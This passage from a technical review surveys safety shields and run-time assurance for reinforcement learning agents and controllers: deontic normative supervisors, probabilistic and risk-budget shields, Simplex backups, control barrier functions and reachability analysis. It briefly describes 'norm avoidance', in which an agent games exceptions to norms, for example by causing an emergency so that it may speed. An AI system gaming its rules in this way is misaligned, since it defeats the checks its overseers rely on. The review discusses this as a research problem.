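Apart from repairs, all these shields enforce a rule that the designer fixed in advance. But the rule for a robot exploring unknown terrain grows as the robot discovers obstacles. With n possible obstacles there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many to prepare a shield for each, and computing a new shield each time the robot finds an obstacle may take too long.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one shield per possible obstacle beforehand and combine the relevant ones at run time. The combined shield starts with the actions that all of them permit. If avoiding one obstacle requires turning left and avoiding another requires turning right, no such action exists, and a moving robot may not be able to stop instead. The algorithm therefore removes such dead ends with the same kind of backward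 pass that solves a safety game. Monitors that can halt a program would not need this step, and Schneider observes that several of them together enforce all their policies at once.

Separate shields for safety properties can be combined because every enforceable safety property has a unique most permissive controller, so the separate shields don't exclude anything the combination needs. Liveness properties don't have a unique most permissive controller.

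The robot may also discover an obstacle too late to avoid it. To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat all terrain outside sensor range as unsafe. The robot keeps its current shield, which confines it to the area it has observed, until its position lies within the region that a new shield can protect. In their navigation experiments, preparation took a few minutes and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing from scratch was up to five times slower. A few seconds per update may still be too long for a fast vehicle. The method also assumes that obstacles are stationary and that the possible safety requirements are listed in advance.

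### Social and ethical norms

Laws and social norms are harder to express as a safety automaton because they have exceptions, define terms using other terms, and sometimes conflict. In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues introduced a "normative supervisor" for such rules. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, explains how it works with the example of a red light. A driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a machine also needs definitions stating that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

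The supervisor represents norms in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion holds unless a stronger reason overrides it. At each step, a labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as "the light is red". The supervisor combines these facts with the norms and a constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to do one thing rules out the others. A theorem prover then derives which actions are forbidden, in time linear in the size of the theory, and the agent chooses from the rest. If no action complies, a "lesser evil" module scores each one by how much of the normative system it violates.

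Suppose a car at a red light can wait, turn right or go straight. It must not endanger pedestrians, and it must clear the lane for an ambulance.

| Situation | Wait | Turn right | Go straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, nobody near | complies | complies, by the exception | breaks the red-light rule |
| Red light, pedestrian on the right, ambulance behind | breaks the ambulance rule | breaks the red-light and pedestrian rules | breaks the red-light rule |

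An automaton can handle the first situation if its designer rewrites the prohibition as "do not go straight on red, and do not turn right on red unless it is safe". But the designer has to work out how the norms interact, and redo that work whenever a norm changes. In the logic, the exception is a separate rule that defeats the prohibition.

In the second situation, every action leads to the same error state, so a plain safety automaton gives no basis for choosing between them. Choosing the least bad action requires ranking the violations. Counting them rules out the right turn but leaves the other two actions tied, so the designer must also specify whether the ambulance rule outranks the red-light rule. A shield is designed to keep the car out of this situation, but if an ambulance can arrive at any red light, there may be no winning region to stay in.

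An error state also gives no guidance on what to do after a violation. Many norms apply only then, such as the duty to leave a note after hitting a parked car. Neufeld acknowledges that the 2022 training method handles such norms badly. If the agent ought to do a, and ought to do b if it doesn't do a, the theorem prover treats b and a third action c as equally forbidden, although b is better.

Unlike a shield, the supervisor needs no model of the environment, which makes it easier to apply. But it checks only the current step, so it cannot keep the agent out of situations in which every action breaks a norm.

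### Filter or training signal

Neufeld compared using the supervisor to filter a trained agent's actions with using it to penalise forbidden actions during training, so that the agent learns to avoid them. The test was a small Pac-Man game in which eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points but violates a duty of benevolence. The results are averages over 1,000 test games.

| Training | Filter during test games | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
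|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Score only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Score and norm penalty | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Score and norm penalty | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped violations but ruined the play of an agent that had learned to rely on eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out a road is private only when it reaches the gate and has to turn back, when it could have planned another route. The agent trained with penalties planned better but still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the filter with penalties produced the best scores and the most wins, with one accidental violation when Pac-Man ran into a ghost just as it became edible. Because the filter was used only in the test games, the comparison doesn't show how an agent would play after training with it.

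In a larger maze with two ghosts, the filter alone allowed slightly more violations than penalty training alone, about 0.043 ghosts eaten per game compared with 0.034. Neufeld suggests that Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two frightened ghosts and had to eat one. The agent trained with penalties learned to avoid some of these traps, which a filter that judges one step at a time cannot do.

In one version of this training, the agent estimates future violations separately from future score. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected score. Doubling every penalty doesn't change which action it picks, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. In the larger maze, however, this strict priority led Pac-Man to stay at the starting position, where it could not break the norm. Another version adds the two estimates together with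 a weight, and choosing that weight raises the same problem as choosing a penalty.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an algorithm that maximises reward among policies that satisfy a deontic formula. An example is the obligation to ensure that the agent has at least a 0.5 probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a pit. A single run cannot show whether the agent has met this obligation, so the obligation fails Schneider's first condition and a monitor cannot enforce it as it stands. The algorithm instead checks each candidate policy against an MDP. Makarova and Abbas prove that it reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall. They don't yet deal with conflicts between norms.

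A doctoral thesis by Alcaraz (2026), *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, focuses on whether a norm applies in a given context. Advisors representing different stakeholders argue that a norm doesn't apply, or offer counterarguments that reinstate it. A symbolic program then decides whether the norm applies, and the agent learns from that decision. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work.

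Exceptions also create a risk that Alcaraz calls "norm avoidance", in which an agent may learn to game the norms instead of following them. For example, a delivery car that is allowed to speed in an emergency could earn more reward by causing one. An automaton with a flat speed limit doesn't have this loophole, but it would also stop the car from speeding in a real emergency.

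## What can a shield promise when some risk is unavoidable?

A safety game ignores how likely each event is, so an absolute shield can block too much. If a drone's motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step in the air, and a failure means a crash, the shield would keep the drone on the ground. A drone already in the air would have no safe action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem for systems with unreliable sensors. A model that leaves out sensor failures is too optimistic, but one in which the sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. The compromise is probabilistic safety, which requires the chance of reaching a bad state to stay below a threshold.

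This threshold usually needs a time limit. The drone's motor has about a 0.01% chance of failing within 100 steps, but over ten million steps a failure is almost certain. If the drone flies forever, it crashes with probability one under every policy, so no lower threshold is achievable. Designers therefore often use a finite horizon of h steps, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), another version of the Pac-Man paper, adds that errors in a model learned from data accumulate over longer horizons.

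### Calculating the lowest achievable risk

Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state within h steps of state s. In a bad state this is 1. In any other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

x_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_{h−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. This is a dynamic program. It starts from a horizon of zero and computes each longer horizon from the one before, in time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

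In the review's drone example, suppose the wind carries the drone off course 10% of the time. From cell 4A, the drone then has a 10% chance of hitting a building if it flies north and is certain to hit one if it flies east, so the lowest one-step risk in 4A is 10%. From cell 3A, flying east leads to 4A with probability 0.9 and to 4B otherwise, while flying north leads to 3B or 4B. If the drone can avoid a collision for one more step from both 3B and 4B, the two-step risk from 3A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% for flying east and zero for flying north.

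A shield can use these numbers to decide which actions to permit. It sets a threshold ε and permits an action if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the risk over the horizon at or below ε by acting as safely as possible. The shield blocks flying east from 3A when ε is 5%, but permits both directions when ε is 10%.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

With a fixed threshold, an agent may reach a state in which every action is too risky. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield permits action a in state s if

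δ · r(s, a) ≤ min over actions a′ of r(s, a′)

where r(s, a) is the lowest achievable risk after taking a, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent always has a move.

However, the comparison ignores the absolute level of risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits an action with an 80% risk if the safest action carries a 40% risk, but blocks an action with a one-in-a-million risk if the safest action carries none.

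In the smallest Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues' agent won 84% of its training games with the δ-shield and 4% without it. In a simulated warehouse where a forklift has to avoid other vehicles, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%. However, the researchers acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still violate the rule with high probability, because the shield calculates the risk of each action by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. They considered assuming the worst subsequent choices instead, but this could leave the agent with no permitted action.

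### How permitted risks add up

The review illustrates this with a rule that the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%. The agent can choose between a safe action A and a risky action B, and it meets the rule if it takes B at most once.

Suppose B carries an 8% risk. At the first step, the agent could take B and then A from then on, for a total risk of 8%, so the shield permits B. If the agent survives, the same reasoning applies at the next step, so the shield permits B again. An agent that takes B twice has a risk of 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%, and one that takes it at all four steps has a risk of 28.4%.

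Over longer runs the difference can be much larger. If an agent takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The review discusses two alternatives. The shield could always block B, but in other environments the same rule would block every action even though safe policies exist. Or it could permit B only if the agent has not taken it before. The review favors ignoring past risks, because shields that count them tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and block actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped.

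A shield that ignores past risks gives a weaker guarantee than a threshold on the whole run. It guarantees only that whenever it permits an action within the threshold, the agent still has a sufficiently safe way to continue. Ignoring past risks is reasonable partway through a run, since they can no longer cause harm. A threshold for the whole run has to count them because it covers every run that might unfold from the start, including those that end badly.

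Recent shields often make this weaker promise. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation tractable. The agent may then reach a state where no action is safe enough, and there the shield permits only actions close to the safest. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves past risk out of its test.

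A simple way to limit the risk of a violation over a whole run is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a backup policy trained to be as safe as possible. At step t, the agent may take its own action only if the chance of a later violation is below a limit εₜ, assuming the backup policy takes control from then on. Otherwise the backup policy acts. If the limits add up to at most ε, the chance of a violation in the whole run is also at most ε, provided the risk estimates are correct and the backup policy is safe enough from the start. For a total of 10% over 100 steps, each limit could be 0.1%.

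These limits make the agent less flexible. They prevent it from taking a single 5% risk, even if it takes no others and its total risk is only half of what the rule allows.

### Why no shield can permit exactly the safe policies

A shield with a memory could track the risks that the agent has actually taken, and so might seem able to avoid this problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield of the usual kind can avoid it completely. They ask for two properties:

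- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- **Permissiveness:** if a policy already meets this threshold without a shield, the shield never changes its choices.

An absolute shield has both properties when ν = 0. But for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield has both.

The counterexample has five states: a start, a left state, a right state, a goal and a crash. From the start, the agent moves to the left or right state with probability ½ each. In either of these, it can act carefully and reach the goal, or act recklessly and crash. The threshold is 50%.

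| Choice in the left state | Choice in the right state | Chance of a crash | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0% | yes |
| reckless | careful | 50% | yes |
| careful | reckless | 50% | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 100% | no |

A permissive shield has to allow the reckless action in the left state, because blocking it would interfere with the policy in the second row, which is safe. It also has to allow the reckless action in the right state, because blocking it there would interfere with the safe policy in the third row. But a shield that allows both also permits the policy in the last row, which always crashes.

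Remembering the agent's history doesn't help the shield here, because the history that leads to the left state is the same whether the agent would have been careful or reckless in the right one. The threshold applies to all possible runs taken together, but the shield observes only one. More computing power wouldn't help either, because the shield would still lack information about what the policy would have done in the other state.

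The proof also works for other thresholds with a small change to the environment. For a threshold of 10%, the first step could lead directly to a crash with probability 5%, to the left and right states with probability 5% each, and otherwise to the goal. One reckless choice then brings the total risk to exactly 10%, and two bring it to 15%.

Heck and colleagues also showed that δ-shields can allow unsafe actions and block safe ones. Suppose the risk threshold is 10% and δ = 0.5. If the safest action has a 10% risk, the δ-shield also permits an action with a 14% risk, and an agent that takes it can no longer meet the threshold. In a different environment, the safest action might have no risk and the only alternative a 5% risk. The δ-shield blocks the alternative there, even though every policy is safe.

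### Measuring the risk already taken

A shield that tracks past risk must assume something about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions. Both use V_min(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. If the agent makes a choice d in s and then acts as safely as possible, this probability is Q_min(s, d). A choice can be a single action or a random mixture of several.

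The difference Q_min(s, d) − V_min(s) is the extra risk that a choice adds. The incurred risk of a run is the sum of these extras, each weighted by the probability of reaching that point:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ))

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and dₖ₊₁ is the choice the agent makes at that point. The sum includes the choice being considered. The optimistic shield permits that choice if the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s₀), the difference between the threshold and the lowest risk achievable from the start.

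Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action with no immediate risk or a risky one that leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The last stage carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does, so the lowest achievable risk is 10%. With a threshold of 20%, the budget for extra risk is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

Suppose the policy tosses a fair coin at the first stage to choose between the two actions. If it acts safely afterwards, the risky action leads to a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the safe action to 0.1. The average is 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is within the budget of 0.1, so the optimistic shield permits the coin toss.

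In the same example, this shield can let the policy exceed the 20% limit. If the policy always takes the risky action at the second stage, the extra risk there is 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. After the safe first action, the weight is 0.5 and the incurred risk rises to 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. After the risky first action, the weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the incurred risk rises to 0.0855. Both are below 0.1, so the shield permits the second risky action on either path. Because the policy takes that action on both paths, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.0405 = 23.05%.

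The optimistic shield allows every safe policy, but it also allows some unsafe ones. It guarantees only that the choices made along the observed path could belong to a safe policy.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other branch. It measures how much risk the agent has avoided compared with the worst possible policy, whose total risk in this example is 27.1%. To reach the 20% threshold, the agent must avoid 7.1 percentage points of risk. The coin toss avoids only 4.05 points, so the shield blocks it and requires the safe action, which avoids 8.1. After that, the shield permits anything, because even the worst continuation has a total risk of 19%.

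The pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the threshold, but it also blocks some safe policies. In the five-state example, it permits only the careful actions, so it blocks a policy that tosses a coin at the first stage and acts safely at the second, even though that policy's total risk is only 14.5%.

### Choosing which safe policies to allow

The careful-only shield leaves some of the permitted risk unused. In the five-state example, the designer could allow the reckless action in the left state and forbid it in the right, or the reverse. They could also allow the reckless action with probability at most p in the left state and at most 1 − p in the right, for any p between 0 and 1. The worst permitted policy would then crash with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 50%.

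Heck and colleagues call each of these shields saturated. A saturated shield keeps every agent within the threshold, and any shield that permitted the same policies plus another would be unsafe. They proved that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and none permits everything the others do. The designer has to choose among them, and a sensible choice depends on the agent's goal.

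They therefore build shields from examples of the agent's behaviour. The procedure starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's histories and choices, testing the effect of permitting each choice in turn. If the worst policy the enlarged shield allows is still within the risk threshold, the procedure keeps the addition; otherwise, it discards it. The order matters because an unimportant choice early in the log can use up allowed risk that the agent needs for a more useful choice later.

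An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each episode. It blocks a new choice when the agent first proposes it, and may permit it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield during an episode would be faster but unsafe. In the five-state example, the shield would let an agent that reached the left state be reckless there, because it had not yet permitted anything in the right state. An agent that started with the same shield and reached the right state could be reckless there for the same reason. Together, the two updates would allow the policy that always crashes, even though each looks harmless alone.

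### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem. The table shows results for a greedy agent that ignores safety on the smaller drone task. Without a shield, this agent reached a bad state in 24.0% of runs. The additive δ-shield allows actions whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's risk, rather than within a multiple of it.

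| Shield | Bad outcomes, 5% threshold | Choices allowed | Bad outcomes, 20% threshold | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 23.4% | 81.3% | 24.2% | 100% |
| Built online | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

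(The figures for the pessimistic, optimistic and online shields are estimates from simulations, which is why one of them slightly exceeds the unshielded rate.)

The optimistic shield barely reduced the risk. The pessimistic shield allowed no more choices than an absolute shield, even when the threshold permitted a 20% risk. The shields built from the agent's behaviour kept the risk within both the 5% and 20% thresholds and allowed more choices, but the gain was large only at 20%. At 5%, the shield built from a log allowed about one choice in four, compared with one in five for the absolute shield.

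The additive δ-shield changed abruptly from blocking nearly all risky choices to blocking nothing. It did better in the larger drone task, where it allowed 91.5% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 74.3% for the shield built from a log, and kept the risk at 13.9%, within the 20% threshold. But a δ-shield's construction doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays below the threshold, so a designer has to check each agent and environment separately.

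Heck and colleagues also built shields that ignore the history but still check the worst policy they allow. These also kept to the threshold but were often much more restrictive. In the smaller drone task at 20%, one of them allowed only 23.9% of the greedy agent's choices. In the power management task, such a shield sometimes allowed more than one that used the history, because an action allowed in one history was allowed in all the others.

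The shields required modest computing resources. A shield built from a log usually needed about 40,000 steps of data to approach its best level of permissiveness. The slowest shield handled about 700 queries a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The largest model had about 87,000 states, though, and the method works only if all the transition probabilities are known.

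In each of the four environments, at least one policy avoided the bad states completely. The experiments therefore tested how well shields manage avoidable risks, and are less informative about environments where even the safest policy carries some risk.

### Letting the agent allocate a risk budget

In the five-state example, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the state it did not reach. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this problem by having the agent commit to a risk budget for each possible next state before the next state is known.

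They add a number q to every state of the MDP, which is the highest probability of a later violation that the agent may still accept. At the start, q equals the threshold. With each choice of action, the agent also assigns a budget α(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield imposes two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of reaching the next states, must not exceed q.
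- No state may receive a budget below β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from that state.

In the five-state example, the agent starts with q = 0.5. It can assign a budget of 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, which lets it be reckless only on the left. It can also do the opposite, or assign 0.5 to each and choose the reckless action half the time. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would then exceed 0.5. These limits allow all three safe policies in the table and rule out the policy that always crashes.

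This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the shield now receives information that an ordinary policy doesn't supply. But the agent has to learn how to set budgets as well as how to act, so an engineer cannot simply attach this shield to a finished policy that outputs only actions.

In the safety proof, the average budget never rises from one step to the next, so it never exceeds the original threshold. Bad states have a budget of 1, because β is 1 there. The probability of reaching them therefore can't exceed the threshold, because otherwise those states alone would push the average budget above it.

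This works only if the bound β is at least as high as the true risk. Ordinary value iteration, which repeats the dynamic program from the beginning of this section, approaches the true risk from below, so it gives an underestimate if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore used interval iteration, a variant that also computes an upper bound.

Their guarantee covers training and later use, and has no time limit. It assumes the engineers know the safety-relevant transition probabilities. They also proved that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the threshold. If β is approximate, the result approaches this optimum as the approximation improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

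The experiments used thresholds from 0.1% to 5%. The largest experiment, a Pac-Man game, had over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent met its threshold throughout training in every task. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent in tasks where a short but dangerous route led to the reward, partly because it had to find a safer route.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this earlier result by some of the same authors. It proves that, under mild assumptions, such a shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The method uses ranges of transition probabilities instead of exact values, so engineers can use it when they have to estimate the probabilities from data.

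### Budgets based on a learned cost estimate

Many environments have no model from which to calculate β. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces it with a critic, a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost of each action. The agent again sets budgets along with its actions. If a proposed mixture of actions would exceed the current budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average is within budget. If even that action's estimated cost exceeds the budget, the shield selects it anyway.

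The resulting guarantee depends on the accuracy of the critic. If its largest error for any state and action is Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where x₀ is the starting budget and γ is the discount factor for costs. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound and an error of 0.1 adds 20. Most of the paper's experiments used a cost limit of 10, so an error of 0.1 would make the bound three times the limit. The actual cost may be much lower. But engineers usually cannot measure the largest error of a neural network over all states, and early in training it may be considerable.

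Even with a perfect critic, ProSh limits only the average cost, as constrained MDPs do. In the paper's example, the best policy under a limit of 0.5 has a cost of 1 in half of its runs. The cost is also discounted. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 times as much as one at the start, so a limit on discounted cost is not a limit on the probability of a collision. The proof that the shield preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

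Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks. In two tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and in two that required circling inside a boundary, it did so after a few steps. In the hardest tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, ProSh's average cost was below the limit, but the variation between training runs extended above it. Only PPO-Saute stayed reliably within the limit on those tasks, and it earned almost no reward.

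## Which other designs place a checked layer over a learned controller?

The shields described so far depend on solving a finite model, which can quickly become too large for systems with continuous positions and speeds, such as cars and aircraft. Control engineers have developed enforcement layers whose guarantees come instead from a backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify, a function that measures how much room for recovery is left, or a machine-checked proof. Another design builds the rule into the policy's action probabilities but does not provide a hard guarantee.

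### A trusted backup controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a primary controller that performs well but is unverified, and may be a neural network, with a much simpler backup that only has to keep the system safe. A decision module passes on the primary controller's commands until a safety violation is close, then switches to the backup.

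Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and it already protects human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

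The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The decision module therefore can't just check whether the system is breaking the rule now. In one common version, it does the following at every step:

1. It predicts the state that the primary controller's command would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state.
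3. It passes the command on if the simulated manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends somewhere the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as at a standstill or in a holding circle. Otherwise, it starts the backup manoeuvre immediately.

If the backup works from the system's starting state, it remains available at every later step, because each accepted command has passed this test. As with a shield, this guarantee holds for any primary controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety verification.

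A Simplex system is usually more restrictive than a shield with an exact model, because it accepts only states from which its particular backup works. If a car's backup can only brake, the system will keep the car from approaching an obstacle even when the car could steer around it.

The backup controller doesn't have to be reliable as long as the simulation is accurate, so it can be a neural network too. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system can store the last manoeuvre that passed the test and follow it if the backup controller fails to produce a new one.

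Unnecessary interventions matter as much in practice as missed ones. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

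ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration based on this standard, in which several independent monitors supervise a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The architecture kept the system safe even when the network was defective.

### Choosing when to switch

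Model predictive shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It lets the policy act for one more time step if the backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. A later method, gatekeeper, simulates the policy for various lengths of time, each followed by the backup manoeuvre, and chooses the longest for which the whole trajectory is safe.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) proved that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Gatekeeper lets the policy act whenever model predictive shielding does, provided that gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one time step.

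The difference matters when retreating soon would be dangerous but carrying on would be safe. In one simulation, a robot must travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle that fills its width repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot can hide in a side pocket, and the goal is also a safe place to stop. Partway to the goal, the robot may not have time to return to the pocket but could still finish the trip safely. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the robot could retreat after the next 0.1 seconds, so it keeps sending the robot back to the pocket. Gatekeeper looks up to ten seconds ahead and lets the robot go once the hallway will be clear for long enough.

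Over five runs, the robot never reached the goal with model predictive shielding, which left the original controller in charge 55.3% of the time. With gatekeeper, the robot reached the goal, and the original controller was in charge 87.5% of the time. Gatekeeper's longer search took about 11 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but running the simulations in parallel removed the difference.

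These experiments used hand-designed controllers, and a learned policy may be harder to simulate. While the robot is between the pocket and the goal, its safety depends on the controller behaving as predicted. If a policy chooses actions at random or is still learning, the system would have to set the policy's actions for that period in advance. Kim and colleagues also note that both methods depend on an accurate model and a good backup policy.

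### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system leaves the primary controller in full control until nearly the last moment, then switches entirely to a backup controller. The intervention can be abrupt, and the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual by measuring how close the system is to a state from which it can no longer be kept safe.

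Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and approaching it at v metres per second. Its acceleration u can be anything from −1 (full braking) to 1 metre per second squared. At full braking, the car needs v²/2 metres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues use a function for this example that amounts to

h = 2d − v²

This is zero or positive exactly when the car can still stop in time. The filter must keep it from becoming negative, which it does by requiring

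dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it must do so. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so the car never passes the point of no return.

For the car, dh/dt = −2v(1 + u). With the simple choice α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1

At 2 metres per second, this gives the following limits.

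| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 8 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 5 m | 6 | 0.5 |
| 4 m | 4 | 0 |
| 3 m | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

If the policy's acceleration command exceeds the limit, the filter reduces it to the limit. With several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's. For many systems this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough to repeat at every step.

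A Simplex system that checked the same car ten times a second would permit full acceleration until the car was about 2.4 metres from the wall, and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function starts to intervene at 6 metres, so it brakes more gently. But it also restricts some accelerations that would still be safe, so it doesn't satisfy minimal interference in the sense used for shields. The designer can adjust this by changing α. With α(h) = 5h, it wouldn't intervene until 2.8 metres, but it would then have to brake much more sharply.

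People notice the difference. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator. Compared with a filter that took over at the last moment, a smooth one gave drivers more sense of control and comfort and was at least as robust. (Both filters used a safety function learned from data.)

The difficult part is finding a suitable h. The distance d alone doesn't work because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition gives the filter nothing to adjust. Several standard methods derive h from the equations of motion, but they often assume unlimited controls. The resulting h may classify a state as safe when the real brakes are too weak to keep it safe.

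The designer can get around this by defining h as the smallest safety margin that would occur during a backup manoeuvre started now. The result respects the limits of the controls because the manoeuvre does, but it also inherits the manoeuvre's limitations. In Kim and colleagues' hallway experiment, a filter of this kind left the original controller's commands unchanged only 28.8% of the time, and the robot never reached the goal.

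### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the best possible safety function instead of looking for an adequate one. It starts with a function l(x) that gives the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with a negative value if the system has already failed. The value of a state is the largest margin that the system can maintain from then on:

V(x) = max over control signals of the smallest l(x) at any future time

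The car's best strategy is to brake fully, which leaves d − v²/2 metres to spare. The barrier function h is twice this value.

In most systems there is no such formula, so a computer has to calculate V numerically. With discrete time steps, it repeats

V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of V(next state)}

until the values stop changing. This is the continuous counterpart of the backward pass that solves a safety game. The states with V ≥ 0 correspond to the winning region and form the largest possible safe set. If there are disturbances such as wind, the calculation can treat them as an opponent, just as the game does.

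This calculation also grows quickly as variables are added. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) applied it to a car on a race track, using five variables for its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. Adding two more variables with 17 values each would bring it to 46 billion. They put the practical limit at about six variables unless the system's structure lets engineers divide the problem.

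They also tested how well other methods approximate the largest safe set. Each method supplied the safety function for a filter, which supervised a racing controller in 100 simulated runs. The false safe rate is how often the function classified an unsafe state as safe.

| Method | False safe rate | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | reference | 100% |
| Barrier function from a backup manoeuvre | 2.35% | 73% |
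| Barrier function by backstepping | 8.52% | 86% |
| High-order barrier function | 25.51% | 68% |

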